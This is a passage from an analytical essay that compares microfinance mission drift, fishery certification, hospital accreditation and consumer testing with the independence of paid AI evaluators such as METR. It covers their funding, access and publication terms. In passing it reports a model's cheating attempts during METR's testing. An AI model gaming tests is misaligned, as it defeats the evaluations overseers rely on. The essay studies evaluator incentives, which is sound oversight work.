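In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Mersland, who worked on *From NGOs to banks*, offered two explanations for the larger loans. The lenders may have moved to richer clients, or better funding may have let them offer their existing clients more suitable loans. If borrowers had simply prospered and qualified for more, the average loan would probably have grown gradually, so the sudden jump suggests that the lenders changed what they offered or whom they offered it to, though it doesn't show which.

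These results can fit with Mersland and Strøm's finding of no drift across the industry, because few lenders converted (only 5% in one of the comparison studies). An average that counts every lender equally would barely change if the converted lenders drifted, even though they served almost a quarter of the world's microfinance borrowers by 2010. A survey of AI evaluators could understate drift in the same way if it counted every organisation equally, because one or two of them do much of the outside testing.

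Return on equity, the profit on shareholders' own money, was lower than predicted for the first five years, counting the year of the change, and higher after that. With most other prediction methods, the return over the whole period was lower than predicted, so the early shortfall may have outweighed the later gains. If pressure from investors also builds over several years, an evaluator's first reports after it becomes a company would provide little evidence about how it will behave later.

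### Compartamos and SKS

Compartamos began as a nonprofit in 1990 and became a company in 2000 and a bank in 2006. In April 2007 its owners sold 30% of the shares to the public for about $450 million, none of which went to the bank. Investors wanted the shares because Compartamos earned yearly returns on equity above 50%, which it did by charging borrowers high rates. Its income from lending in 2007 was 68% of the amount it had lent, according to Armendáriz and Szafarz. The four largest lenders that named poverty reduction as their main mission averaged 17%. Muhammad Yunus, Grameen's founder, accused Compartamos of becoming the kind of moneylender that microfinance existed to replace.

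Managers and other private investors received about $150 million from the sale, which is a lot for shares in a business that donors had helped to build. Owners with a public purpose held about two-thirds of the shares, among them the original nonprofit, the American charity ACCION and the World Bank's investment arm. Mersland and Strøm therefore overstate the private gain when they write that the sale earned "a handful of people" a $450 million fortune.

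Defenders of Compartamos argued that profits had paid for its growth from about 60,000 clients in 2000 to roughly 600,000 at the end of 2006, far more growth than donors would have financed. They also expected such profits to attract competitors, who would bring prices down. Nearly all of Compartamos's borrowers were women, and the loans were small by Mexican standards, so it had not obviously stopped serving the poor.

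An experiment that began in 2007 tested whether Compartamos needed to charge its borrowers so much. The economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman had the bank charge lower interest rates in randomly chosen regions. Over 29 months, borrowing in those regions grew enough to keep the bank's profits about the same. Compartamos could therefore have served more people at lower rates without reducing its profits. Competitors did not cut their rates in response, which weakens the argument that competition soon brings high profits down.

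SKS, an Indian lender, also started as a nonprofit in the late 1990s and moved its lending into a company in 2005. Its membership grew from about 600,000 in March 2007 to almost 7 million three years later. Its share offering in August 2010 raised about $350 million, a little under half of which went to the company. Its founder, Vikram Akula, argued that only the capital markets could supply enough money to reach all of India's poor.

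Two months later the government of Andhra Pradesh, the state where SKS and several of its rivals were based, issued an emergency order that severely restricted microfinance. Lenders had competed there so aggressively that many households had borrowed from several at once, and local reports blamed harsh debt collectors for dozens of suicides. The order made lenders register and limited how they could collect debts. Politicians also encouraged borrowers not to pay. The repayment rate in the state fell from almost 100% to roughly 10%, and by mid-2012 SKS's shares were more than 90% below their offer price. That year the Associated Press reported that an investigation commissioned by SKS had linked its employees to at least seven of the suicides, though SKS denied responsibility.

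Defenders of the microfinance companies answered that moneylenders and other informal sources accounted for far more of people's debt. *Access to Finance in Andhra Pradesh*, a 2010 survey of rural households by Doug Johnson and Sushmita Meka, found that 82% had an informal loan and only 11% had one from a microfinance company. The state also ran a competing lending programme, so it had its own reasons to restrict private companies. These points make it hard to know how much suffering the companies caused. But the companies still sold loans aggressively, and even a small loan can leave a poor household with too much debt.

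The usual measures of drift would not have revealed either problem. SKS made small loans to groups of poor women, as it had when it was a nonprofit. Spandana, another lender at the centre of the Andhra Pradesh crisis, had an average loan of $199 in 2007, only $11 more than that of BRAC, the Bangladeshi nonprofit whose mission also includes literacy and health. Critics objected to Compartamos's prices and to how much SKS lent and how it collected, none of which average loan size measures. Even a lender that reaches poor borrowers may do them little good. D'Espallier and colleagues cite six experiments that found microcredit had only a limited effect on poverty in the short to medium term.

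Measures for AI evaluators could fail in the same way. An evaluator might keep working for the same developers and testing for the same dangers as often as before, while its reports became less useful to the public.

The Andhra Pradesh crisis also shows how far a loss of trust can spread. Borrowers stopped paying careful lenders as well as reckless ones, because the order and the politicians' campaign covered them all. If one paid AI evaluator hid a serious danger, governments and the public might likewise stop believing others that had behaved well. An evaluator that softened a report would bear only part of that loss, so fear of exposure would not deter it enough to protect the field.

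### Whom an organisation hires

In *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010), Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado compared BancoSol and Caja Los Andes, two Bolivian lenders that had grown out of nonprofits. Both had to combine banking with a social mission, and neither could hire many people with experience combining the two.

BancoSol hired experienced loan officers, some from finance and others from social work or development, and tried to unite them around its mission. The officers came to distrust one another, and the conflict damaged the bank's performance. Los Andes instead hired young graduates with little work experience, so fewer of them arrived with fixed loyalties to banking or charity. It trained them in its own way of lending and rewarded them for doing it well. Los Andes avoided open conflict and grew steadily.

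This comparison covers only two organisations, which also differed in their leaders and lending methods. An organisation can also move away from its mission without internal conflict. Staff who have learned to take pride in running a good lending operation may not object when it gradually moves to richer clients, whereas BancoSol's former social workers at least had a reason to complain.

For an AI evaluator, the closest counterpart to BancoSol's mix of staff is a team of former developer employees, academic researchers and commercial managers. Training them all in a common method could reduce disputes over how to score a test. But the evaluator would probably want to keep some disagreement over whether a test is worth running, especially when a client is paying for it. It is useful for staff to ask why nobody has examined a danger that is unprofitable to study, even if the question slows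 the work down.

### When the customer is not the beneficiary

Microfinance borrowers are the people the lender exists to help, whereas AI developers pay for evaluations meant to benefit others. This difference matters more than any of the numbers above. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) calls a hybrid organisation "integrated" if its customers are also its beneficiaries, as in microfinance, and "differentiated" if one group pays and another benefits. A charity that sells management training to companies to pay for teaching street children is differentiated.

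Customers give an integrated hybrid some protection against mission drift. A borrower knows what the loan cost and whether the collector was abusive, and may be able to switch lenders. That protection is weak if there is no other lender or if people borrow in desperation, as the cases of Compartamos and SKS suggest. But a microfinance lender that cuts its costs can often help both its customers and its shareholders, which is why Mersland and Strøm could find pressure for profit without finding general drift.

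In a differentiated hybrid, the beneficiaries don't pay for the service, so they can't withhold payment if it gets worse. If the training business takes up the managers' time and the children's lessons suffer, the companies that buy the training won't complain. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair therefore put much of the responsibility on the board, which has to monitor the social work as closely as the sales.

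An AI evaluator that sells tests to developers is closer to a differentiated hybrid. The developer pays, but the evaluation should protect users, bystanders and anyone else the model might harm. Most of these people do not know the evaluation took place, and they cannot switch to a stricter evaluator.

The evaluator faces one difficulty that the training charity doesn't, because its customers care what it finds. Companies that buy management training have no interest in what the street children learn, so they have no reason to interfere with the lessons. A developer pays for the same test that serves the public, so a change that pleases the developer can directly harm the people the test should protect.

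Cross-subsidy poses a greater risk to independence in evaluation than in lending. When a better-off borrower's interest helps pay for a poor person's loan, the better-off borrower does not mind who receives it. But if an evaluator spends the surplus from a developer's fees on independent research, that research may embarrass the developer, which could end that funding by taking its business elsewhere. An evaluator could therefore use developers' money to do more public-interest work than before and still become less free to do it well.

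The interests of developers and the public partly overlap. A developer may want an honest test so that it can fix a fault before release or earn outsiders' trust. Faster and cheaper tests could also let an evaluator examine more models. So commercial income need not make an evaluator worse. But microfinance's fairly reassuring averages offer only weak reassurance about evaluators, because the people who pay for microfinance have more reason than developers to want the service to be good.

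### Signs of drift in an AI evaluator

Mission drift is hard to detect if the mission is vague. MicroCapital, a microfinance news service, summarises research that distinguishes a gradual loss of interest in the original mission from a mismatch between an organisation's published mission and what it does. An evaluator that promised only to make AI safer could describe almost any project as part of its mission. Outsiders could check its work against a more specific promise, such as studying deception in unreleased models and publishing the findings.

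An evaluator's choice of topics is the closest equivalent to a lender's choice of clients. Suppose an evaluator starts with ten researchers, all studying questions that no developer would pay for. Five years later it has 40 researchers, 26 of whom run tests for developers. The share working on the original kind of question has fallen from 100% to 35%, but the number has risen from ten to 14, so the paid testing may be financing an expansion of that research. If the number had fallen to six, paid testing would have displaced the original mission. A donor should therefore ask for both the number and the share. The donor should also ask who decided what to study, because developers could influence the 14 researchers' topics without paying for them directly.

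Evaluations can lose depth even when they cover the same topics. One large loan is cheaper to run than ten small ones. Similarly, an evaluator can run its existing tests on a new model for little extra money, while investigating a new kind of danger might take months and lead nowhere. An evaluator that lives on fees may therefore come to repeat its old tests on every release. To check for this, outsiders could look at how many staff days each model gets, how much access the evaluator has, and how many of its tests are new. Some repetition is useful, since METR's long-run trend in time horizons depends on comparable measurements. If an evaluation was cut short, that may also have been the developer's decision.

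Milder findings would be the most worrying sign and the hardest to interpret. They might mean that the evaluator has become lenient or that developers have fixed their safeguards. As with Gujarat's auditors, it would help to compare the same evaluator's paid and unpaid work from the same period. The comparison should separate findings about weak safeguards or broken commitments from findings about dangerous abilities, which a developer may not mind. If an evaluator calls similar weaknesses "serious" in its unpaid reports and "limitations" in its paid ones, better safeguards are unlikely to explain the difference. Someone who doesn't know who paid should judge whether the weaknesses were similar. With only a handful of reports a year, a difference could still easily be chance.

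Readers also need to know what share of its work an evaluator publishes. Suppose it completes 20 paid projects and publishes ten reports, two of which contain serious findings. The rate of serious findings would appear to be 20%, but if six of the ten unpublished projects also had them, the true rate would be 40%. Even an evaluator with good reason to withhold a report could publish a list of every project it has begun, with the topic, whether the developer paid, whether a report came out and, if not, why. The developer would need to agree to this in the contract, before either side knew the results.

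Outsiders should collect some of these figures themselves. Reichert's results differed by a factor of two between voluntary reports and other data, and evaluators have at least as much reason as lenders to present themselves well. Donors could require access to an evaluator's project records as a condition of a grant. They should start before the evaluator takes much money from developers, so that they have a baseline for judging its later work.

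## When income grows with the number of approvals

Certifiers and accreditors resemble a paid AI evaluator more closely than microfinance lenders do, because they also sell judgements that other people rely on. A certifier decides whether a product meets a standard, and an accreditor does the same for an institution such as a hospital. Many are nonprofits funded by membership fees, logo licences or a share of the sales of labelled goods. This income rises when the organisation approves more applicants and falls when it withdraws an approval.

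An organisation that earns money only from those it approves has a stronger reason to be lenient than an evaluator that gets its fee whatever it finds. In the earlier worked example, an unfavourable report only made the evaluator more likely to lose a $4 million client, so honesty cost it $1.2 million on average. An organisation paid only for approvals loses the whole $4 million when it refuses such a client. With a one in ten chance of exposure, honesty then pays only if exposure would cost more than $40 million, up from $12 million.

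An organisation that writes its own standard can also approve more applicants by lowering it. Inspectors can then apply the standard honestly and still pass almost everyone. The main restraint is that a label or certificate is worth little once people stop trusting it.

### The Marine Stewardship Council's blue label

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) is a London charity that the conservation group WWF and the food company Unilever founded in 1997. It sets a standard for sustainable fishing and licenses a blue label for seafood from fisheries that meet it. Companies that use the label pay according to how much seafood they sell with it. According to the MSC's *Progress and Partnership in Sustainable Seafood* (2026), logo licences brought in 93.2% of its £36.9 million income in the year to March 2026, while donations and legacies brought in 1.9%. Licence fees were 7% of the budget in 2006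 and 49.4% in 2011, according to *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013).

Sales of labelled fish came to 1.5 million tonnes in the latest year, so MSC earned roughly £23 a tonne. If a stricter standard excluded a tenth of that fish and shops found no certified replacement, MSC would lose about £3.4 million a year, five times what it gets from donations. But a scandal that made supermarkets drop the label could cost MSC almost all its income.

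Outside certifiers, not MSC, decide which fisheries pass. Each fishery chooses and pays its certifier, and Christian and colleagues reported that most certifications cost between $15,000 and $120,000, none of which went to MSC. The certifiers don't receive MSC's royalties, but they still have an incentive to pass fisheries, because a fishery that passes needs yearly audits and later a full reassessment. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010) warned that lenient certifiers might expect to get more of this work.

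Inside MSC, standard-setting and licensing income are less separate. A wholly owned subsidiary licenses the logo (Marine Stewardship Council, 2025). In March 2026, four of the five people on the subsidiary's board were MSC trustees or MSC's chief executive.

Christian and colleagues examined all 19 formal objections that conservation groups and others had filed against MSC certifications. Only one stopped a certification. The 17 fisheries that passed despite an objection made up 12% of certified fisheries but supplied 35% of certified seafood by weight. They concluded that the MSC's principles were too lenient and let certifiers interpret them too generously.

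Only one of 19 objections succeeded, but the standard for objections was very hard to meet. An objector had to show that "no reasonable certification body could have reached such a decision" on the evidence. Nearly every objection would fail against a certifier that scored fairly, but also against one that always chose the most generous defensible score, so the success rate can't be used to tell them apart. Objecting was also expensive. The fee was up to £15,000 until MSC cut the maximum to £5,000 in 2010, and a Danish group withdrew its objection because of the cost.

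The dispute over Pacific hake shows how weak rules can lead even an impartial certifier to a lenient result. The stock was shrinking when the certifier assessed the fishery, and a new scientific assessment in 2009 showed that the stock was at greater risk than scientists had thought. The adjudicator ruled that the certifier could ignore the new assessment because it had appeared after the certifier's own work began. Even if the certifier had considered it, the rules would have allowed certification despite the predicted decline.

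Critics and MSC have also disagreed about how to measure the result. Rainer Froese and Alexander Proelss calculated in 2012 that 31% of the certified stocks were overfished, which they defined as being below the size that gives the largest sustainable catch. Agnew, Gutiérrez and colleagues, a group that included MSC staff, replied in *Rebuttal to Froese and Proelss* (2013) that this was not the internationally accepted definition. The usual threshold is about half that size. The stricter definition would often count a well-managed stock as overfished, because fish numbers naturally rise and fall around the target. But by MSC's own count, 16% of 45 certified stocks were still being caught too fast, and that figure does not depend on how small a stock must be to count as overfished.

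The best evidence against a certifier comes from the one objection that succeeded, which concerned mackerel from the Faroe Islands. Christian and colleagues call the scores in that case flagrantly inflated. The objection came from a Scottish government agency, and Scottish boats fished for the same mackerel, so the procedure worked when an objector had money, expertise and a strong reason to use it. A single case can't show how common inflated scores are, or that the certifier's fee caused the inflation in this case.

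According to WholeFoods Magazine, MSC replied that an objection is not simply won or lost, and that most of the fisheries concerned had made changes. This is a fair defence of the procedure, but it doesn't show that those fisheries deserved to pass. The critics had interests too, since several worked for groups whose objections had failed.

The programme has since grown from 183 certified fisheries in 2012 to 624 in March 2026, with another 39 under suspension. The suspended fisheries were 6% of the total but caught less than 1% of the fish. Certifiers may be sparing the big fisheries, or big fisheries may be better able to pay for research and management. In 2019, fear of losing royalties did not stop certifiers from suspending every certified fishery for north-east Atlantic mackerel, a major European catch, after scientists reported that the stock had shrunk.

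Objections still go to an independent adjudicator. When the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) received one in 2024 against an Australian orange roughy fishery, the certifier had to answer the criticisms and the MSC took no part, according to the MSC's *At least one notice of objection has been received* (2024).

The scores could provide better evidence of bias than the objections do. To be certified, a fishery needs at least 60 points out of 100 on every indicator and an average of at least 80 on each of three principles. If certifiers were inflating scores to pass their clients, averages should cluster just above 80, as the Gujarat auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit. Independent experts could rescore a random sample of fisheries to check whether inflated scores caused the cluster.

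### Hospitals that pay their accreditor

Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays only hospitals that meet federal safety requirements. A hospital can show that it meets them through a state inspection or by hiring a government-approved private accreditor. The largest is the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits most American hospitals.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2017 that the Joint Commission charged about $18,000 on average for an inspection, plus a yearly fee of up to $37,000. Even with the highest yearly fee, a hospital would pay less than $130,000 over the usual three-year cycle, a small sum for an organisation with thousands of clients. A reputation for harshness could still reduce the commission's income, because hospitals can move to a rival accreditor or go back to state inspection.

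The *Journal* also found that fewer than 1% of hospitals lost their Joint Commission accreditation in 2014, although about 350 accredited hospitals violated Medicare's requirements that year. The Joint Commission says it gets hospitals to correct their faults, which helps patients more than revoking accreditation would. The low rate of revocation is equally consistent with that explanation and with a wish to keep clients. Records of how soon the faults returned would help to decide between the two.

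Joint Commission Resources, an affiliate of the Joint Commission, sells advice to hospitals, including ones the Joint Commission accredits. The two organisations have long had rules against sharing information about individual clients. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, doubts that such barriers are enough. Its *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026) warns that an accreditor might overlook faults at a consulting client to make its advice look effective. Some people who wrote to the agency feared instead that accreditors would exaggerate faults to sell more advice. When CMS first consulted the public in 2018, it called the link between buying advice and getting favourable treatment a hypothesis, and asked what information could prove or refute it.

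CMS has evidence that accreditors miss serious problems. State inspectors used to revisit a sample of accredited facilities and compare their findings with the accreditor's. If the accreditor had missed even one serious deficiency, its inspection counted as a failure. In 2019 the failure rate for hospitals was 42%, averaged across all accreditors. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office reported that the Joint Commission had missed serious deficiencies at 78% of the hospitals where state inspectors found any.

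Careless or unlucky inspectors could produce such figures without being biased. Suppose every hospital has two serious problems, and the accreditor and the state each have an independent 60% chance of noticing each one. The chance that the state catches a given problem and the accreditor misses it is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. The state would find at least one problem that the accreditor missed in 42% of hospitals, the same rate CMS reported. The accreditor would catch problems that the state missed just as often, but CMS's rate does not include those cases.

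The rate also ranged from 8% for home health agencies to 46% for critical access hospitals, which are small rural hospitals. Accreditors charge every type of facility, so the fee alone cannot explain the variation. To test for bias, CMS would have to count errors in both directions and check whether accreditors missed more at facilities that also bought advice.

To examine the effect on patients, Lam and colleagues (2018, *BMJ*) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals, 2,847 of them accredited by the Joint Commission, with 1,063 that relied on state inspection. They used data on about 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 or over and separate surveys of patients' experience.

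| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant in the study, and they point in opposite directions. Patients at Joint Commission hospitals did no better than those at hospitals with other accreditors.

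These results give hospitals little reason to pay for accreditation to improve patient outcomes, but they don't show that fees corrupted the accreditors. If fees had made accreditors so lenient that many dangerous hospitals passed, accredited hospitals should have done worse than state-inspected ones, and they did not. However, the two groups differ in size and location, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for this. It's also possible that neither kind of inspection has much effect on whether patients survive.

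Other research is more favourable to accreditation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, found 15 studies that linked accreditation with better results for patients and five that found no benefit. In some of these studies, hospitals that complied better with the accreditor's standards had lower death rates. An accreditor's detailed scores can therefore be informative even when nearly every hospital passes. Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*, also found that accredited hospitals did better at giving recommended treatments. Most of these researchers worked for the Joint Commission, which had an interest in that finding.

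In June 2026 CMS issued rules, effective a year later, that bar accreditors from running mock inspections for a client before its first real inspection or in the 12 months before a renewal (CMS, 2026). Accreditors can still sell advice during the first two years of a three-year cycle, so an accreditor could inspect changes in the third year that it had recommended in the first.

The revisits that produced the 42% figure stopped in 2020. CMS will instead watch accreditors at work, and those that score badly will have to publish a plan for improvement, according to a CMS fact sheet (2026). Observation shows whether inspectors know how to do the job, but it is a weaker test of honesty than Gujarat's unannounced re-checks because inspectors are likely to be stricter when the government is watching.

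### The doctors' association and the heating pads

In August 1997 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, agreed to lend its name to the appliance maker Sunbeam. For five years the AMA's logo would appear on Sunbeam home health products such as thermometers, heating pads and blood-pressure monitors, which the AMA did not plan to test. Sunbeam would pay the AMA a royalty on sales, and the AMA would not endorse competing products.

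Doctors and consumer groups objected immediately, and within two weeks the AMA's board was trying to drop both the royalties and the exclusivity. Sunbeam refused to change the contract and sued. Several senior AMA executives lost their jobs, and in 1998 the AMA paid Sunbeam $9.9 million to settle. The AMA also adopted principles for its dealings with companies that rule out product endorsements. Sunbeam went bankrupt in 2001 after an accounting scandal, before the original deal would have ended.

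The AMA never assessed Sunbeam's products, so Sunbeam's money could not have biased its assessment. The deal shows how quickly an association can damage its reputation when everyone can see that it is selling its approval. MSC also earns a royalty on labelled sales, which it openly discloses, but an outside certifier has at least assessed the fish.

### Buying the product instead

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit founded in 1936, tests goods such as cars and washing machines. It buys them anonymously at ordinary shops and dealers, refuses free samples and carries no advertising. Most of its money comes from readers. A manufacturer that dislikes a review cannot cancel a contract or refuse to supply the next model. In terms of the honesty condition, the manufacturer has almost no fees to take away.

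This works because anyone can buy the product, and a reader about to spend $1,000 on a refrigerator will pay a little to avoid a bad one. Consumer Reports has millions of such readers and does not depend on any one of them.

Evaluators that are independent of manufacturers can still make mistakes. In January 2007 Consumer Reports, which had no client to please, announced that most of the infant car seats it had tested failed in crashes, some of them disastrously. The federal road safety agency repeated the tests and found that the side impacts had been equivalent to a crash at about 70 miles an hour instead of the intended 38. Consumer Reports withdrew the report within two weeks. The agency found the error quickly because it could get the same seats and test them again.

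Consumer Reports has also moved partly towards income that grows with approvals. It earns commissions when readers buy through links on its website, and it licenses a "CR Recommended" mark to makers of products that score well. A manufacturer still can't pay for a test or a better score, but a new recommendation can now bring in money that a poor rating would not.

An AI evaluator can test anything a developer sells to the public by opening an ordinary account, paying for its own tokens and publishing what it finds. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments already rely on public products and information, and they consider such assessments valuable but insufficient. Developers do not sell access to the model versions they use only internally, their security procedures or their records of safety decisions. An ordinary customer also could not have bought the access that METR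 had to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning.

AI developers can also change a model or the software around it at any time after a test, whereas a reader's washing machine is the same as the one Consumer Reports tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An evaluator that buys access would need to keep buying it and repeating its tests.

Finding subscribers would also be harder. A business might pay to learn which model makes fewer mistakes in its accounts, but few people would subscribe to learn whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, since everyone benefits from that knowledge whether or not they paid for it. An evaluator funded by subscriptions could therefore stay independent of developers and still gradually focus on the questions its customers care about most.

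### When a finding works like a pass mark

Most AI evaluators publish findings rather than award pass marks, so reporting a serious weakness puts only their next contract at risk. Detailed findings also give readers more to check than a certificate does. If evaluators published their scores as well as their conclusions, outsiders could check whether suspiciously many scores fall just on the safe side of a limit.

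A finding can serve as an approval even if the report never uses the word "approved". For example, if an evaluator concludes that a model falls below a danger threshold in the developer's safety framework, the developer can go ahead with the launch. An evaluator whose contract included paid work after each launch, such as monitoring the released model, would earn more when it found the model safe enough to release.

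Licensing would have a similar effect. If an evaluator charged developers for the right to advertise its results, only those with good results would pay. Its income would then grow with the number of good results, even if it never issued a certificate. It could avoid this by charging only for the test and letting anyone quote the published report for free.

The pressure will grow if customers, insurers or governments begin to require a certificate. The compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are a step toward this. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has thousands of clients and can lose one with little effect, but an evaluator that certified four developers would lose a quarter of its certificates by failing one of them.

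Separating the standard from the inspection, as MSC does, could also be useful in AI, where evaluators commonly design, run and interpret their own tests. If one organisation wrote the test and several others applied it, outsiders could see whether a lenient result came from the test or from the evaluator. But every evaluator would then share the test's weaknesses. If its threshold ignored new evidence, as the rules for Pacific hake did, honest evaluators could all clear the same dangerous model.

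## What developers control besides the fee

A nonprofit evaluator that refuses every fee still needs developers to give it access to unreleased models, whereas Consumer Reports can buy any washing machine it wants to test. Developers decide which version of a model the evaluator tests and for how long, how many free tokens it gets, and often what it may publish afterwards. METR refuses developers' money but depends on their cooperation for much of its work, so it is the best case for judging how much independence an evaluator gains by refusing payment.

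### What METR refuses and what it accepts

Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. METR lists foundations, wealthy individuals, pooled funds and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies. It was once open to donations from developers' employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

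METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Some developers have given it free access for research even when it was not evaluating one of their models. A dispute with one of these developers could therefore slow METR's ordinary work, including work unrelated to that developer.

Donors could remove most of this dependence. In July 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for a compute budget, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. With a similar grant, METR could pay for its use of public models like any other customer, but it still could not buy tokens for models that are not on sale.

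The honesty condition from the earlier example still applies to an unpaid evaluator if V includes everything the evaluator would lose when a developer ends its access. Suppose an evaluator raises $20 million a year from donors, partly because four developers let it see unreleased models. If one of them ends the arrangement after a harsh report and donations fall by 10%, the evaluator loses $2 million a year, twice the fee the client paid in the earlier example.

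Donors might instead give more to an evaluator that lost its access for being frank. Paying clients would be unlikely to do that, which is an advantage of relying on donations. But the evaluator's staff might mind losing access more than losing funding, since many took the job to study models that nobody else outside the company can see.

A developer can also limit an evaluator's access without ending it. It could hand over the next model three days before launch instead of three weeks, or leave out the raw chain of thought, and cite a busy schedule. Sometimes that would be the real reason, but outsiders could not tell whether it was.

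Even an evaluator with good access relies on what the developer chooses to tell it. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025, it had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and its methods would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that, before testing begins, evaluators record what evidence they need. They also suggest that a neutral arbitrator settle disputes over access, and that evaluators be allowed to conclude that they have too little evidence to judge. A developer that withheld information would then risk getting no verdict instead of a favourable one. Apollo Research took a similar approach to withholding judgment when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

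### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so any one assessor may have signed different terms. To see the effect of the published terms, suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased OpenAI model and finds a simple trick that gets past its safeguards.

The first excerpt covers publication. The evaluator may use its results for research, academic publication and teaching, on three conditions:

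- The use is not commercial.
- The evaluator discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information without written permission in advance.
- OpenAI reviews and approves the text in writing before anyone publishes it.

The third condition gives OpenAI the most power, because the published wording does not limit its reasons for refusing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. An accuracy check can catch mistakes, but OpenAI could also use it to dispute the evaluator's judgement. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI could have argued that counting cheating attempts as failures misrepresented the model.

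The ban on commercial use also blocks one way for an evaluator to replace the developer's money. An evaluator that wanted to avoid developers' fees might hope to sell its findings to insurers or to companies that use the model, but under this clause it could not sell them a report on the trick.

The same excerpt makes unreleased models and their outputs confidential, along with anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. The trick is therefore OpenAI's confidential information, even though the evaluator found it. This restriction ends at launch, because it depends on whether the model is public on the proposed date of publication. By then people are already using the model, and the finding can no longer influence the decision to release it.

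Under these terms, each version or snapshot of a model counts separately. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its tests, and developers do not normally sell such versions. If the terms applied, findings from a version like that would stay confidential after the ordinary model came out. The evaluator could try to repeat the result on the public model, but that model's safeguards might prevent it.

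The second excerpt defines confidential information much more broadly, to include everything the assessor learns about OpenAI's business and technology while doing the work, the assessor's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. The assessor must keep all this "in strict confidence" and use it only to perform services for OpenAI. Taken literally, this means an evaluator that learned from OpenAI's failures how to design a better test could not use that lesson on another company's model. The definition excludes information that is already public and anything the assessor already knew or lawfully received from someone else.

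Under the third excerpt, the assessor must keep information confidential for two years after OpenAI discloses it, and must protect trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. Two years is a long time in this field. An evaluator that learned something about GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 might have to wait until June 2028 to publish it, even though OpenAI already had a successor, GPT-6 Astra, by September 2026.

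Confidentiality also does not cover non-commercial research based on the public version of a model, but this exception may not apply to every assessor. The third excerpt uses the terms "Researcher" and "Receiving Party" where the first two use "Supplier", so it may come from a different contract. An assessor bound only by the first excerpt would still need OpenAI's written approval.

Finally, the assessor may disclose information when a law or court order requires it, after trying to limit the disclosure and letting OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This covers a subpoena but not an evaluator's own decision to warn a regulator about the trick before launch, although a whistleblower law or another part of the contract might cover that.

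Some of this secrecy is justified, since publishing the trick before OpenAI fixed it would help attackers. But the terms are worrying because OpenAI decides what is confidential even though it has an interest in the verdict, and under the excerpted terms the evaluator has no one to appeal to.

### How access shaped two METR reports

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and had only an informal understanding that the review would be limited to confidential material. But OpenAI's reviewers included communications staff, whose usual job is to protect the company's image, even though a security engineer could have checked for trade secrets just as well. Either side can also end an informal understanding at will, which gives an evaluator another reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

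METR could freely publish anything based only on public information, so OpenAI's legal power covered the findings that outsiders could not have learned any other way.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, but had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

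The companies kept two other powers. They could redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice to readers. A company could also leave the pilot silently and for any reason until it approved private information for the report.

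Suppose six developers join such a pilot and the two with the worst safeguards silently leave halfway through. The evaluator publishes a report on the other four, and readers assume it represents the whole industry. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's pilot. But the option to leave silently affects an evaluator even if nobody uses it, because the evaluator needs each company's cooperation until that company gives its final approval.

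METR attributes the silent exit to its need for strong working relationships with companies. The same need made it slower to object to redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Careful authors cut weak, minor claims. This biases a report only if equally weak claims that favor the company stay in. Readers probably lost more from the decision about comparisons. Customers and legislators would like to know which developer is the most careless, but that finding is also the most likely to make a company withdraw.

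METR stood by its conclusions and disclosed these pressures, so readers can allow for them. Readers would have had trouble learning about them any other way. METR (2026) classifies information about its funding and its relationships with developers into six levels of confidentiality, so outsiders learn the more sensitive details only if METR publishes them. These pressures arose without any payment from the companies, so refusing fees cannot be enough to make an evaluator independent.

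### FrontierMath

At METR, access exerted pressure without money. At Epoch AI, a developer's money came with terms that Epoch could not reveal.

Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written original problems for it, many of which would take an expert hours or days to solve. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper on the benchmark.

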